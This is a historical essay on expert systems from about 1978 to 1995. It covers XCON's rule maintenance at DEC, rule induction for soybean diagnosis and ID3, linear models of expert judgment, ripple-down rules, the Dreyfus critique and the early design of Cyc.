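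The 1994 scores give a rough measure of coverage after some twenty years of work on such knowledge bases. (DXplain was still in service in 2025, when researchers compared it with language models.) A program could miss a disease because nobody had written a profile for it, or because the numbers in its profile ranked it too low. Writing more profiles would fix only the first problem. In both cases the doctor saw only a ranked list of other diseases.

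## XCON and the cost of keeping rules correct, 1978 to 1990

XCON was the best-known commercial success among expert systems, and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large American computer maker, had to keep its rules correct year after year. No hospital had to do this for MYCIN, which never reached a ward. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began XCON in December 1978 under the name R1, and DEC began using it regularly in manufacturing in January 1980.

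DEC let its customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical VAX-11 had about 90 components. Orders often left out something essential or combined parts that would not work together. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew up the layout that technicians used to build the machine. DEC had already tried and failed three times to automate this work with conventional programming.

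### How XCON's rules fired

XCON chained forward, from the customer's order to a complete layout. It held the order and the partly finished layout in a working memory. The engine fired one rule at a time, and each firing changed the memory and therefore which rules could fire next. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) includes a rule about a circuit board that connects terminals to the computer. The rule applies only when the current subtask is placing boards of this family in backplanes, the rows of slots they plug into. The program must already have picked this board, and the board must not yet have space on the panel where the terminal cables attach. A suitable backplane must have enough free slots, and the program must know that backplane's position and present load. If all these conditions hold, the rule starts a new subtask to check for panel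 space instead of placing the board, and the rules for that subtask take over.

When several rules applied at once, the engine preferred a rule whose conditions included all of another's plus others, assuming its author had meant it for that special case. An engineer could therefore handle an exception by adding a narrower rule without changing the general one. With enough knowledge at each step, XCON could place the components in an order that never required it to undo anything, although McDermott had expected it to propose steps, test them and back up after a bad one.

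### From 250 rules to 6,200

McDermott wrote the first 250 rules in about three months, using two manuals and the help of a DEC engineer who had already divided the task into subtasks. This version could configure simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. DEC's experts then checked its output on harder orders, and each mistake they found led to several new rules. By September 1979 there were 750 rules, and the special cases had taken twice as many as the basic task.

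The experts were also poor judges of when they had told everything they knew. They insisted they had done so for two subtasks, so McDermott wrote those parts as ordinary code. More knowledge turned up later, and the team had to replace the code with rules.

That autumn six experts checked XCON's layouts for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. At least 38 of the orders, or 76 percent, were therefore right, just above the 75 percent DEC had been promised. Ten of the mistakes concerned details finer than the human editors normally worked out. People at DEC expected the program to reach 90 percent soon. Instead, from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. An engineer sorted the reports into five groups of roughly equal size: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, bad input, and confusion by the person reporting. Only the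 first three were failures of XCON's own knowledge, so those failures affected about 24 percent of orders, no better than in the test. McDermott thought this was because XCON had still processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

Some of the growth came from new demands. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and XCON added the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that this made the layouts useless for assembly, because the factory preferred to build what it could while somebody asked the customer about the rest. The team added about 50 rules so that XCON laid out incomplete orders twice, with and without the added parts. Customers' special requirements and floor plans each took about 100 more rules. Repairs prompted by the problem reports added another 100 or so.

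The counts for the years after 1980 come from "R1 Revisited", a 1984 retrospective by Judith Bachant of DEC and McDermott, and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987). KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune* summarises "R1 Revisited".

| Date | Rules (approximate) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
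| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| 1982 | 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, give a count of about 3,500 rules, which was probably a year or two old when they published it. Roughly half of the rules added since the prototype refined knowledge of the original task, about 35 percent dealt with new types of computer, and 15 percent covered additions to the task such as cables and floor layout. By then XCON was configuring over 97 percent of VAX-11 orders, though perhaps not all without mistakes. McDermott had worried in 1981 that DEC's managers thought of XCON as a program that someone could finish, rather than as an expert that would always make some mistakes.

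### What the upkeep cost

By December 1980 DEC had 12 people working on XCON. A manager led three people who collected component data, five who maintained and extended the rules, and three who passed information to and from the program's users. Most of the 12 were engineers with no background in AI. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, that the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. DEC later trained its maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

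A rough calculation supports this. McDermott estimated that the work up to the 50-order test took less than one person-year, which is under 2.7 hours for each of the 750 rules. According to Bobrow and colleagues, growing from about 700 rules to 3,500 took over 50 person-years. That is at least 36 hours for each added rule, more than 13 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair because the later work included correcting old rules, describing thousands of components and making the program run faster, but DEC had to pay for all of that to keep XCON in service.

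By contrast, Hayes-Roth estimated in *Knowledge-Based Expert Systems*, a survey from about 1984, that the engineering time per rule had been halving every two years. Hayes-Roth worked for Teknowledge, a company that sold tools for building expert systems, and the estimate covered only the time to develop a system. The same survey put the number of expert systems under maintenance in the United States at ten, so hardly anyone yet knew what upkeep would cost.

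For DEC the expense was worth it. Hayes-Roth cites a company figure of $10 million saved per year, and Bobrow and colleagues had heard that XCON repaid its development cost every few months. Both claims come from DEC or people close to the project, but they are consistent with each other. Assuming a person-year cost $100,000, 50 person-years would come to $5 million, or six months of the reported savings. The savings came largely from speed. Customers paid once their machines worked, so a missing cable could delay payment for a whole system. XCON's layouts were also more uniform than the editors', which let DEC tune the factory to them.

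### Why a new rule costs more in a large base

A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. With 800 rules, about XCON's size in 1980, there are 319,600 pairs. With 10,000, the number Hayes-Roth thought expertise in a whole profession would require, there are 49,995,000. That is 12.5 times as many rules but 156 times as many pairs. Someone adding a rule must consider 800 existing rules in the smaller base and 10,000 in the larger.

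In XCON, a new, narrower rule could fire before an old one and change the working memory so that the old rule no longer applied. Engineers often wanted this. When they didn't, reading the two rules might not reveal the problem, because neither mentioned the other.

Most pairs can't interfere in this way, because most rules apply only within one subtask. A rule about terminal boards never competes with a rule about where to place a cabinet. Suppose that 800 rules fall into 40 subtasks of 20 rules each. Each subtask has 190 pairs, for a total of 7,600, or 2.4 percent of all possible pairs. If the base grows to 10,000 rules in 500 subtasks of the same size, there are 95,000 such pairs, but anyone adding a rule still has to check it against only about 20 other rules in its subtask. If the 40 subtasks instead grow to 250 rules each, the number of pairs rises to about 1.2 million. The subtasks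 also share working memory, so a board that one rule places early can change the data that rules in a later subtask work from.

The 1980 additions to XCON required almost no change to its existing rules, as McDermott had hoped. But earlier that year the team had spent four person-months rewriting the program in a newer version of its rule language, after which 500 rules did slightly more than the previous 750. About 150 of the rules that disappeared had been redundant or clumsy, such as several narrow rules where one general rule would do. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece, which seemed unavoidable, tends to make a knowledge base hard for people to read, and he expected to need another rewrite.

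Soloway and colleagues reported that by 1987 about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 every working day. The program still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change. Some of the changes would have been necessary even if the rules had not interfered with one another, because DEC kept releasing new products. The 50 percent figure does not separate those changes from repairs.

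DEC responded with RIME, a new rule-based language in which it began writing XCON's successor. Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier the successor would be to maintain, but DEC was still writing it, so their assessment was a forecast. Bachant (1988) describes RIME as a programming methodology, a disciplined way for knowledge engineers to design and develop an expert system. The longer-term aim was a tool that would help acquire the knowledge automatically. Bachant explains that DEC could not yet design such a tool because it did not fully understand XCON's task, even though the program did the task well every day. Clancey had found a similar problem in MYCIN, whose rules worked but did not contain the plan behind them. Other researchers tried to limit maintenance work with ripple-down rules, in which an expert attaches each correction to the rule that failed.

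DEC continued with the approach. In *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), Barker and O'Connor looked back on a decade of work on a core set of configuration systems.

### The tasks that suited written rules

Bobrow and colleagues compared XCON with two other projects they considered successful. Pride, at Xerox, helped engineers design the path that paper takes through a copier. The Dipmeter Advisor, at the oil services company Schlumberger, interpreted measurements of how rock layers tilt around a borehole. From these they drew advice on choosing a task. It should take an expert an hour or two, come up routinely and be worth a lot of money. There should be plenty of past cases, and an expert who has solved many of them and badly wants the system to work. They warned against anything that depends on understanding English, complicated spatial or causal relations, or people's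 intentions. A task that needs a lot of common sense was "a tar pit that should be avoided". (Cyc's founders had set out two years earlier to write down exactly that.)

Hayes-Roth's list is similar but adds two useful tests. The expert should be able to solve the problem over the telephone, which rules out skills that depend on sight or touch, and experts should agree on what counts as a correct answer. MYCIN's judges often disagreed about that. A DEC layout was easier to judge because the parts either fitted and worked together or they didn't.

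We can't tell from three successes which of these conditions were necessary, and meeting them did not guarantee a useful product. Another Xerox group spent three months on a prototype called Darn, which diagnosed faults in a disk unit that was taking up 30 to 50 percent of the repair staff's resources. By the time the group resumed work after a three-month pause, Xerox had replaced the unit with one that had a single, easily swapped circuit board, and nobody needed the rules. Even XCON depended on a lucky choice. McDermott nearly started with DEC's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components as the machine he chose, and he thought that DEC would then probably never have adopted the program.

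### What ended the boom

*Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) reprints a 1985 forecast that the AI market would grow from $719 million that year to over $4.2 billion in 1990. Expert systems made up only a tenth of the 1985 total, and computers for AI work made up half. Many of these computers were built specially to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. By the late 1980s ordinary workstations ran Lisp well enough for less money, and the makers of the special machines lost their customers. That part of the market's collapse had little to do with rules, and XCON itself ran on DEC's standard computers.

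Some researchers had expected disappointment. At a 1984 conference panel, printed as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale spoke of "deep unease" among those who had been in the field longest. The software companies also had trouble in the market. Teknowledge, which expected sales of $3 million to $6 million in 1983, had revenue of only $12 million in 2000. Most of the companies on a 1997 list of over 60 expert system products had disappeared by then, and the survivors had generally moved into electronic commerce. Gaines also points out that training courses and the web gave companies other ways to spread scarce expertise, and that ordinary business software absorbed much of the technology.

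Maintenance was a separate cause. *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections on the site Software Memories, gives several technical reasons for the failure, including the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules, the programs' inability to benefit from large amounts of data, and the assumption that experts already had the necessary rules in their heads. One person's memory can't settle how much each cause mattered. But DEC found upkeep hard even with a trained staff and a reported return of millions of dollars a year, so a company with a less valuable problem had little reason to keep paying for it.

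Rules remained in use where people had set the knowledge themselves, as with company procedures, tax rules and building codes. "Business rules" software lets managers write these as explicit conditions, and one of its suppliers, Blaze Software, grew out of an expert systems company. Product configuration software also survived, though *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, traces a move from rule-based programs like XCON to model-based ones, which keep the description of the parts and the limits on combining them separate from the method of finding a layout.

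Some factories also kept using rules for expert judgment. The drug company Eli Lilly used a commercial tool called G2 to build a system that monitored its fermentation tanks. Within a few weeks, the system's conclusions reliably matched those of the plant's expert, Phil, and it saved him 40 hours a month. Colleagues called it "Phil in a box". When it detected a problem or could not reach a confident conclusion, it paged Phil or an assistant. Phil and many of the plant's other experienced staff took early retirement in 1993, which left fewer people who could tell when a rule was out of date.

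## Asking experts for rules or learning them from decisions, 1980 to 2000

The builders of MYCIN and XCON got their rules by asking people. Quinlan (1986) wrote in *Induction of Decision Trees* that such interviews usually yielded a few rules per day, for tasks that might need hundreds or thousands. Part of the problem may be that good experts are busy, which a company could solve by paying for more of their time. But if experts can't state their rules, more interviews won't help much, and the rules have to come from somewhere else, such as a record of the experts' decisions.

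Some experts may also not have wanted to help. Vlaanderen (1990) points out in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems* that the early experts belonged to the research team and got credit in its papers, whereas companies in the 1980s often wanted an expert's knowledge to replace the expert, at least in part. Vlaanderen also thought that experts lacked practice at explaining themselves, because they mostly discuss their work with people who share their vocabulary and background.

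### Soybean diseases diagnosed with two sets of rules

In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky of the University of Illinois published a direct comparison of two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set from interviews with plant pathologists. Michalski's program derived the other from plants that pathologists had already diagnosed. The program took one plant with a given disease and searched for a general description that fitted it but no plant with any other disease. It set aside all the plants that the description covered, took one of those left over, and repeated the search until it had covered every plant with the given disease.

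Each plant's record had 35 entries, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. The program learned from 290 plants with 15 diseases, and both sets of rules were then used to diagnose another 340.

A plant rarely fits a rule perfectly, so the system scored the fit from 0 to 1. In the pathologists' rules, the important signs of a disease made up 80 percent of the score and the confirming signs 20 percent. In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, Michalski, Davis and colleagues give the example of a plant found in August with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves. It has all the important signs of powdery mildew and one of the two confirming signs, so powdery mildew scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew scores 0.79. The system diagnoses powdery mildew and lists downy mildew as an alternative because its score is within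 0.2 of the best one.

| Result on 340 plants | Induced rules | Pathologists' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 97.6% | 71.8% |
| Correct disease ranked first or listed as an alternative | 100% | 96.9% |
| No diagnosis | 0% | 2.1% |

The pathologists' rules nearly always put the right disease on the list but often did not rank it first. This suggests that the pathologists could describe each disease well but had more trouble saying how it differed from similar ones. The scoring may explain some of the shortfall, because the researchers had assumed the 80/20 split and applied it to every disease.

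Michie (1985) reports in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* that the induced rules got all but one of the test plants right. His figures come from a 1976 report on the same work, which counted 19 diseases and 376 test plants. The rules of Barry Jacobsen, the pathologist who had worked with the team, got 83 percent. Jacobsen then worked hard to improve them with the computer's help and reached 93 percent. After that he gave up his own rules and used the machine's as his reference.

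Jacobsen's extra work is some of the best evidence on whether experts lack time or ability. Once he had more time and could see his failures, he recovered about 10 of the 16 points that separated him from the machine. Lack of time and feedback had therefore been a good part of the problem, but even a motivated expert didn't close the rest of the gap. If he revised his rules against the same 376 plants, the 93 percent overstates their accuracy.

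An accurate induced rule could still be a poor reason for a diagnosis. The rule for purple seed stain has two sets of conditions, either of which is enough. One set requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. It doesn't require the seeds to be purple. Presumably no other disease in the training plants had that combination. If a new disease did, the rule would classify it as purple seed stain.

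Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham later tried and failed to reproduce the results for the pathologists' rules from a public copy of the data. Her notes, which Bloedorn (1992) passed on in *Soybean data explanation*, describe 144 test plants recorded as having normal stems but also as having fallen over. Someone had probably reversed a yes/no code in the public copy. Correcting this and other contradictions barely changed the rules' average score. The errors are therefore better evidence about the copy than about the original study, but Edwards still had no independent check of the published figures. She also found a leaf disease for which the pathologists' rule required normal or heavier rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or lighter rainfall.

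### How ID3 chooses its questions

ID3, the induction program that most influenced industry, began as a class exercise. In 1978, while teaching at Stanford, Michie asked his students for a program that could learn to predict from features of a chess position whether the side with king and knight would lose to king and rook within a few moves. Quinlan, a visitor from Sydney, also tried the exercise, and he later developed his solution into ID3.

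ID3 takes cases that someone has already classified and builds a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a conclusion. Quinlan illustrates it with 14 Saturday mornings, of which 9 were suitable for some activity and 5 were not. The record of each morning gives the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. The first step is to select one of these for the tree's first question.

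It begins by measuring how mixed the cases are. The measure is 0 bits if all the cases belong to one class and 1 bit if they divide evenly. For 9 and 5 it is

−(9/14) log₂(9/14) − (5/14) log₂(5/14) = 0.940 bits

Asking about the outlook divides the mornings into three groups. The 5 sunny ones include 2 that were suitable, which gives 0.971 bits. All 4 overcast mornings were suitable, so that group scores 0. Of the 5 rainy ones 3 were suitable, which is 0.971 again. Weighting each group by its size gives the uncertainty that remains:

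(5/14) × 0.971 + (4/14) × 0 + (5/14) × 0.971 = 0.694 bits

Asking about the outlook therefore gains 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246 bits. Humidity gains 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so ID3 puts the outlook question first. It then repeats the calculation inside each group. Humidity separates the sunny mornings perfectly and wind separates the rainy ones. The finished tree has three questions, classifies all 14 mornings correctly and does not use temperature.

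For a large collection, ID3 builds a tree from a random subset and tries it on the remaining cases. It then adds some of the cases the tree got wrong to the subset and builds a new tree from scratch. Quinlan reports that this took only a few rounds for collections of up to 30,000 cases with up to 50 attributes each. The method usually finds a fairly simple tree, though not necessarily the simplest.

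### Michie's way round the bottleneck

Michie thought induction could replace most interviewing. His laboratory in Edinburgh tested how well experts could put their knowledge into words and concluded that they could state less of it as the task became more complex. Michie argued that engineers could live with slow interviews if every subject were equally hard to explain, but interviews would fail on the problems where help was most valuable. Experts also train apprentices, mostly with well-chosen examples, and a program that learned from examples could be trained in much the same way.

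The chess work showed how much labour this could save. For a harder version of the endgame, Quinlan chose 49 features of the position and gave 715 examples to ID3, which built an accurate tree in 34 seconds of computing. The best program he could write by hand took him months and ran at a fifth of the tree's speed. But choosing the features also took a lot of human work, which is not counted in the 34 seconds.

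However, a chess master who looked at the tree could not understand any part of it. Michie reports the same result from other chess problems, and from colleagues in industry who worked on circuit-board faults and process control. He thought this was tolerable in some products but worrying in the control software of a nuclear power station. The bottleneck had partly moved, because the machine now had the rules but people could not get the knowledge back out of them.

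His remedy was to divide the problem into smaller ones and induce a small tree for each. WILLARD, a program for forecasting severe thunderstorms, had 30 such modules. Its builders used about 140 examples out of some nine million possible situations, and Michie says it compared favourably with the US national storm forecasting centre on a number of test cases. It could also explain its forecasts on demand. But the trees were readable because people, rather than induction, had divided up the problem.

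Bloomfield, in *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, doubted that experts who can't explain their decisions can choose a good set of examples or list the attributes that matter. The wrong attribute can ruin a decision tree. If every patient in a small collection has a different age, age separates the sick from the healthy perfectly but doesn't help diagnose new patients. An expert would notice that mistake, but might well accept an irrelevant attribute that sounded more plausible. Bloomfield also tested whether Expert-Ease, a commercial program based on ID3, could learn which points on a graph lay on the line *Y* = *X*. It produced a patchwork of ranges for *X* and *Y* instead of the rule that the two numbers had to be equal.

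In *Some comments on rule induction*, Bratko and Michie replied that experts had regularly proved able to supply good examples, and they cited the soybeans as their first case. They wrote that an induction program helps to expose useless attributes if it has enough cases. On the line, they answered that anyone could add an attribute for whether *X* equals *Y*, and that no method can express a rule without the necessary vocabulary. This is right, and it applies to handwritten rules as well. But they also conceded a good deal, because a person who knows to add that attribute has already solved the problem. Michie declared a commercial interest in the dispute, as a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease.

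### The reasons people give and the decisions they make

Psychologists had meanwhile found evidence that people are poor at identifying the causes of their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a stall where shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The share of shoppers choosing each pair rose from 12 percent for the leftmost to 17, 31 and then 40 percent for the rightmost, so position had a large effect. The shoppers attributed their choices to quality, and none mentioned position. When asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

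Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked for their reasons often don't look inward at all. They work out what would plausibly lead someone to make such a choice, which is why outside observers tend to give the same reasons as the people who made it. If experts do this too, an interview may collect a theory of the expert's judgment while the judgment itself works differently. (Researchers now put a similar question to AI models that explain their answers.)

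Results from shoppers choosing between identical stockings may not apply to a pathologist with decades of practice. Because the stockings were identical, any reason the shoppers gave for their choice was bound to be wrong. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon objected in 1980 that people can report quite accurately what they are attending to while they work, and mostly go wrong when someone asks them afterwards for causes. Knowledge engineers applied this idea in protocol analysis, in which the expert thinks aloud while solving a real problem and the engineer studies the transcript.

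Other psychologists skipped the reasons and worked from the decisions. In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, some of them still in training, who had each rated 861 patients as more neurotic or more psychotic. They had nothing to go on but 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights that best reproduced the ratings as a weighted sum:

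rating = *w*₁ × score₁ + *w*₂ × score₂ + … + *w*₁₁ × score₁₁ + a constant

He then compared the psychologists and their models with the patients' actual diagnoses. The models were crude copies of the psychologists but slightly more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists' own ratings.

The usual explanation is that the model always rates the same scores the same way, while a tired or distracted psychologist may rate them differently on two days. If a psychologist's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with the model, and everything the model misses is noise, the psychologist's correlation with the truth will be 0.8 times the model's, or about 0.25 if the model's is 0.31. If the psychologist had also been picking up something important that the model left out, the model should have done worse than the psychologist.

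Robyn Dawes took this further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). One of his examples was graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, and a model of the committee correlated at 0.25. A formula that gave every measure equal weight correlated at 0.48. Equal weights, at 0.34, also beat the models of the clinical psychologists. Apparently the experts helped by knowing which measures mattered and in which direction, but their sense of how much each one mattered added little or nothing.

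All these correlations are low, and everyone in the studies had the same short list of numbers. An interviewer who meets an applicant may notice things that no formula includes. But the result is encouraging for someone who wants judgment written out, because a dozen weights that anyone can read did as well as the expert. Paul Hoffman, an earlier researcher in this field, had called such models "paramorphic" in 1960, meaning that they reproduce an expert's judgments but do not necessarily describe how the expert thinks.

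The choice of training data also matters. Michie describes a student, Helmut Braun, who built a program to forecast the Dow Jones share index and tried training it on a professional forecaster's past predictions and, separately, on the index's actual movements. Michie expected real outcomes to give the better program in general, and Goldberg's patient data fit this, since weights fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46. However, a program trained on outcomes no longer contains the expert's judgment, so people have to check its forecasts or diagnoses separately.

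### From mining knowledge to modelling it

Engineers in the early 1980s often spoke of extracting or mining knowledge, as if the expert already had the rules fully formed in mind. Gaines traces this to the habit of saying that an expert "has" knowledge, which makes it sound like a substance that could be moved into a computer. Observers see only that the expert performs well. Birmingham and Klinker (1993), in *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models*, wrote that experts often find it "difficult, or even impossible" to explain their reasoning. With the tools they reviewed, the engineer chose the program's problem-solving method beforehand, and the expert supplied the facts it needed without having to explain their reasoning.

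Salt, for example, was a tool for design tasks such as configuring elevators. It proposed a value for one part of the design at a time, checked it against the constraints, and revised earlier choices when something didn't fit. The expert therefore had to supply ways of choosing values, the constraints on them, and a remedy for each constraint that a design might violate. In a hypothetical case, an engineer might enter the constraint that the motor must be able to lift a full car. Salt would then prompt for a remedy in case it couldn't, and the engineer might specify the next larger motor. Because each piece of knowledge had a defined role in this method, Salt could detect a missing piece and prompt the expert for it. MYCIN's rule base had no comparable way of revealing its gaps.

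KADS, a European method developed in the 1980s largely at the University of Amsterdam, applied this idea to expert systems in general. It divided a model into separate layers, including one for the facts and concepts of the field, one for the basic steps of inference, and one for the order of those steps. In 1985 Clancey had analysed MYCIN and found a pattern that fits many kinds of diagnosis. The program abstracts from the data (a low white cell count means a patient with weak defences), matches the abstraction to a broad type of disease (an infection with gram-negative bacteria), and then narrows this to a particular one (an *E. coli* infection). KADS collected such patterns in a library. An engineer starting on a new diagnostic program could choose one and use it to guide the questions put to the expert.

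Engineers had several ways to fill in a model besides plain interviews. One was the repertory grid, which comes from a psychological theory of how people form concepts. The expert compares three items at a time and says how two of them are alike and differ from the third. A program then looks for clusters in the answers. This tends to bring out distinctions that an expert uses but might never list if asked directly.

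Birmingham and Klinker are clear that their tools take the problem-solving method for granted and don't help with the analysis needed to find it. After reviewing about thirty systems for acquiring knowledge, including KADS, Vlaanderen thought that knowledge acquisition still seemed to be a bottleneck. Engineers did, however, change what they claimed for their models. The engineer and the expert built a KADS-style model together. They judged it by whether it worked and whether people could understand it, and whether it matched what happened in the expert's head was a separate question.

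### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney had built an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests, and they struggled to keep its rules correct. Compton and Bob Jansen noticed that when they challenged an expert over a conclusion, he justified it instead of reporting how he had reached it, and his justification depended on what he was arguing against. So they stopped asking for general rules. In their new method, ripple-down rules, the expert only has to say why the current case differs from an earlier one.

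In a made-up example, a laboratory program has a single rule, which is to report a probable underactive thyroid if the level of thyroid-stimulating hormone is high. The program stores the case that prompted the rule, a woman who takes no medicines. A new patient also has a high level, so the program gives the same report. The pathologist disagrees because this patient already takes thyroid hormone and probably needs a larger dose.

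The program now shows the pathologist the earlier case beside the new one and lists the differences. The pathologist picks "takes thyroid hormone" and types the correct comment. The program stores this as an exception underneath the first rule, together with the new case. Whenever the first rule applies, the program also checks the exception. If the exception applies too, its comment replaces the general one. The earlier patient's report can't change, because she doesn't meet the condition the pathologist chose.

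A third patient also has a high level, takes no thyroid hormone and is recovering from a severe illness, which can raise the level for a while. The first rule applies and the exception doesn't, so the program again reports an underactive thyroid. The pathologist picks the recent illness as the difference, and the program adds a second exception, which it tries if the first doesn't apply. Unlike an XCON engineer adding a rule, the pathologist never has to look through the other rules or think about the order in which they fire.

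PEIRS, the first large system of this kind, went into routine use at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney in 1991. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, PEIRS started with about 200 rules and grew to about 2,000, all written by a doctor training in chemical pathology. It commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist checked its comments. It went out of use after about four years because the hospital's new information system couldn't send it cases.

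The company Pacific Knowledge Systems then sold the method to other laboratories, whose pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days of training. The median time to add a rule is a minute or two. One knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules in eight years. Work on its rules took about 28 hours in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, which averages at most about two minutes per rule. The largest knowledge base has about 16,000 rules.

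XCON's later rules took at least 36 hours each, about a thousand times as long as the pathologist's two minutes, but the two figures measure different things. The pathologist would have read the report anyway and has already noticed what is wrong with it, so the two minutes cover only choosing a feature. They leave out the work of connecting the program to the laboratory's computers, which the appendix calls a major issue. The pathologist's rules are also narrower. An exception stored under one rule has no effect under another, so an expert may have to enter the same knowledge several times. Most of the figures come from the company, in which Compton holds a small share. Even so, a single doctor maintained 2,000 rules alongside other duties when DEC needed a whole team for XCON.

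The method works best where a program has to attach a comment or label to a case and an expert looks at the results every day, as in interpreting laboratory tests. When the right output is complicated, as in a computer layout, finding the feature that makes a case different is only a small part of the job.

Ripple-down rules could also outperform methods that learned from data. A team at IBM Research compared several ways of cleaning up Indian street addresses. Ripple-down rules did about as well as a decision tree and a statistical learning method on addresses from the region that had supplied the training data, but much better on addresses from all over India. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* suggests that this was because the people writing the rules knew what an address should look like, while the learning methods had only the patterns of one region. The soybean study could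 not have revealed this difference, because its test plants resembled its training plants.

### Whether experts follow rules at all

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician there, thought the search for experts' rules was mistaken. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they describe how people acquire a skill such as driving. A learner changes gear at the speed the instructor named. With practice, the learner starts to respond to things no rule mentioned, such as the sound of the engine. An expert changes gear without deliberating, because the situation resembles thousands of earlier ones and prompts the right response. Experts pressed for rules will give the ones they learned in training, which they no longer use. The Dreyfuses predicted that programs made of such rules might become competent but would not equal the experts.

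The Dreyfuses supported this with a small experiment. The chess master Julio Kaplan played games at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out to him at about one per second, and still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. He seems unlikely to have been working through rules consciously, though he could have been following rules without being aware of them. Gaines remembers similar doubts at a British meeting on research funding that he chaired in the early 1980s, where eminent psychologists told enthusiastic computer scientists that modelling human expertise was unlikely to be useful.

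Much of the evidence from these years fits the Dreyfuses' view of how experts think. Jacobsen's stated rules did worse than rules derived from diagnosed plants, and MYCIN's physicians often could not say why their own rules were right. But the Dreyfuses were too pessimistic about what rules can achieve. MYCIN prescribed about as well as the Stanford faculty, the induced soybean rules agreed with the pathologists on nearly every plant, and a weighted sum slightly outdid clinical psychologists. A program can match an expert's decisions without copying the expert's thinking. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, a method that Gaines thought gave little insight into how people play.

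The Dreyfuses could still fairly reply that in every case where rules did well, including PUFF, a person or an instrument had already done the perceiving, which may be much of the expertise. For example, somebody had looked at the leaf and recorded mildew on its upper surface.

Ripple-down rules don't fully support either side. Pathologists need only a minute or two to name a feature that makes a case different, so they can evidently say something true and useful about their judgments. But they do it one case at a time, and only after they have seen that the program is wrong. A collection of 16,000 exceptions, each with the case that prompted it, is more like the store of remembered situations that the Dreyfuses describe than a theory of pathology.

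Michie considered how to build a robot that could ride a bicycle, a skill Polanyi had used as an example of tacit knowledge. His idea was to record a cyclist and let a program learn from the recording, so that nobody would have to explain how to keep balance. Someone would still have to decide what to measure and how often.

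## Cyc's design and first decade, 1984 to 1995

Interviews, rule induction and ripple-down rules are all ways to collect what an expert knows about a speciality. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who had worked at Stanford, thought that expert systems lacked the knowledge experts share with everybody else. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began to write that knowledge down at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The project's name, Cyc, comes from "encyclopedia".

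### One cause for two problems

In *CYC*, the article that set out the plan, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named brittleness and the amount of labour as the main limits on large programs. They traced both to a lack of common sense, the knowledge that an encyclopedia's writer assumes every reader has, such as the fact that nothing can be in two places at once.

The best-known illustration comes from Lenat and Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. The spots are rust, but the program has rules about spots and no rule that the patient must be alive, because no doctor would think to mention it. A person who runs out of specialised knowledge falls back on general knowledge, such as that cars are not alive and so don't get diseases.

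The 1985 article gives a less silly example. An expert enters the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have *x*?" and the patient answers yes, the patient has *x*. The rule looks sensible to people because they know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The names are only labels to the program, and the rule might as well read "if F083(A, B, C) was D, conclude F002(B, C)". The rule works until a patient lies, perhaps about using drugs. The engineers then add a list of things that people lie about, and have to revise it whenever people become embarrassed about something new.

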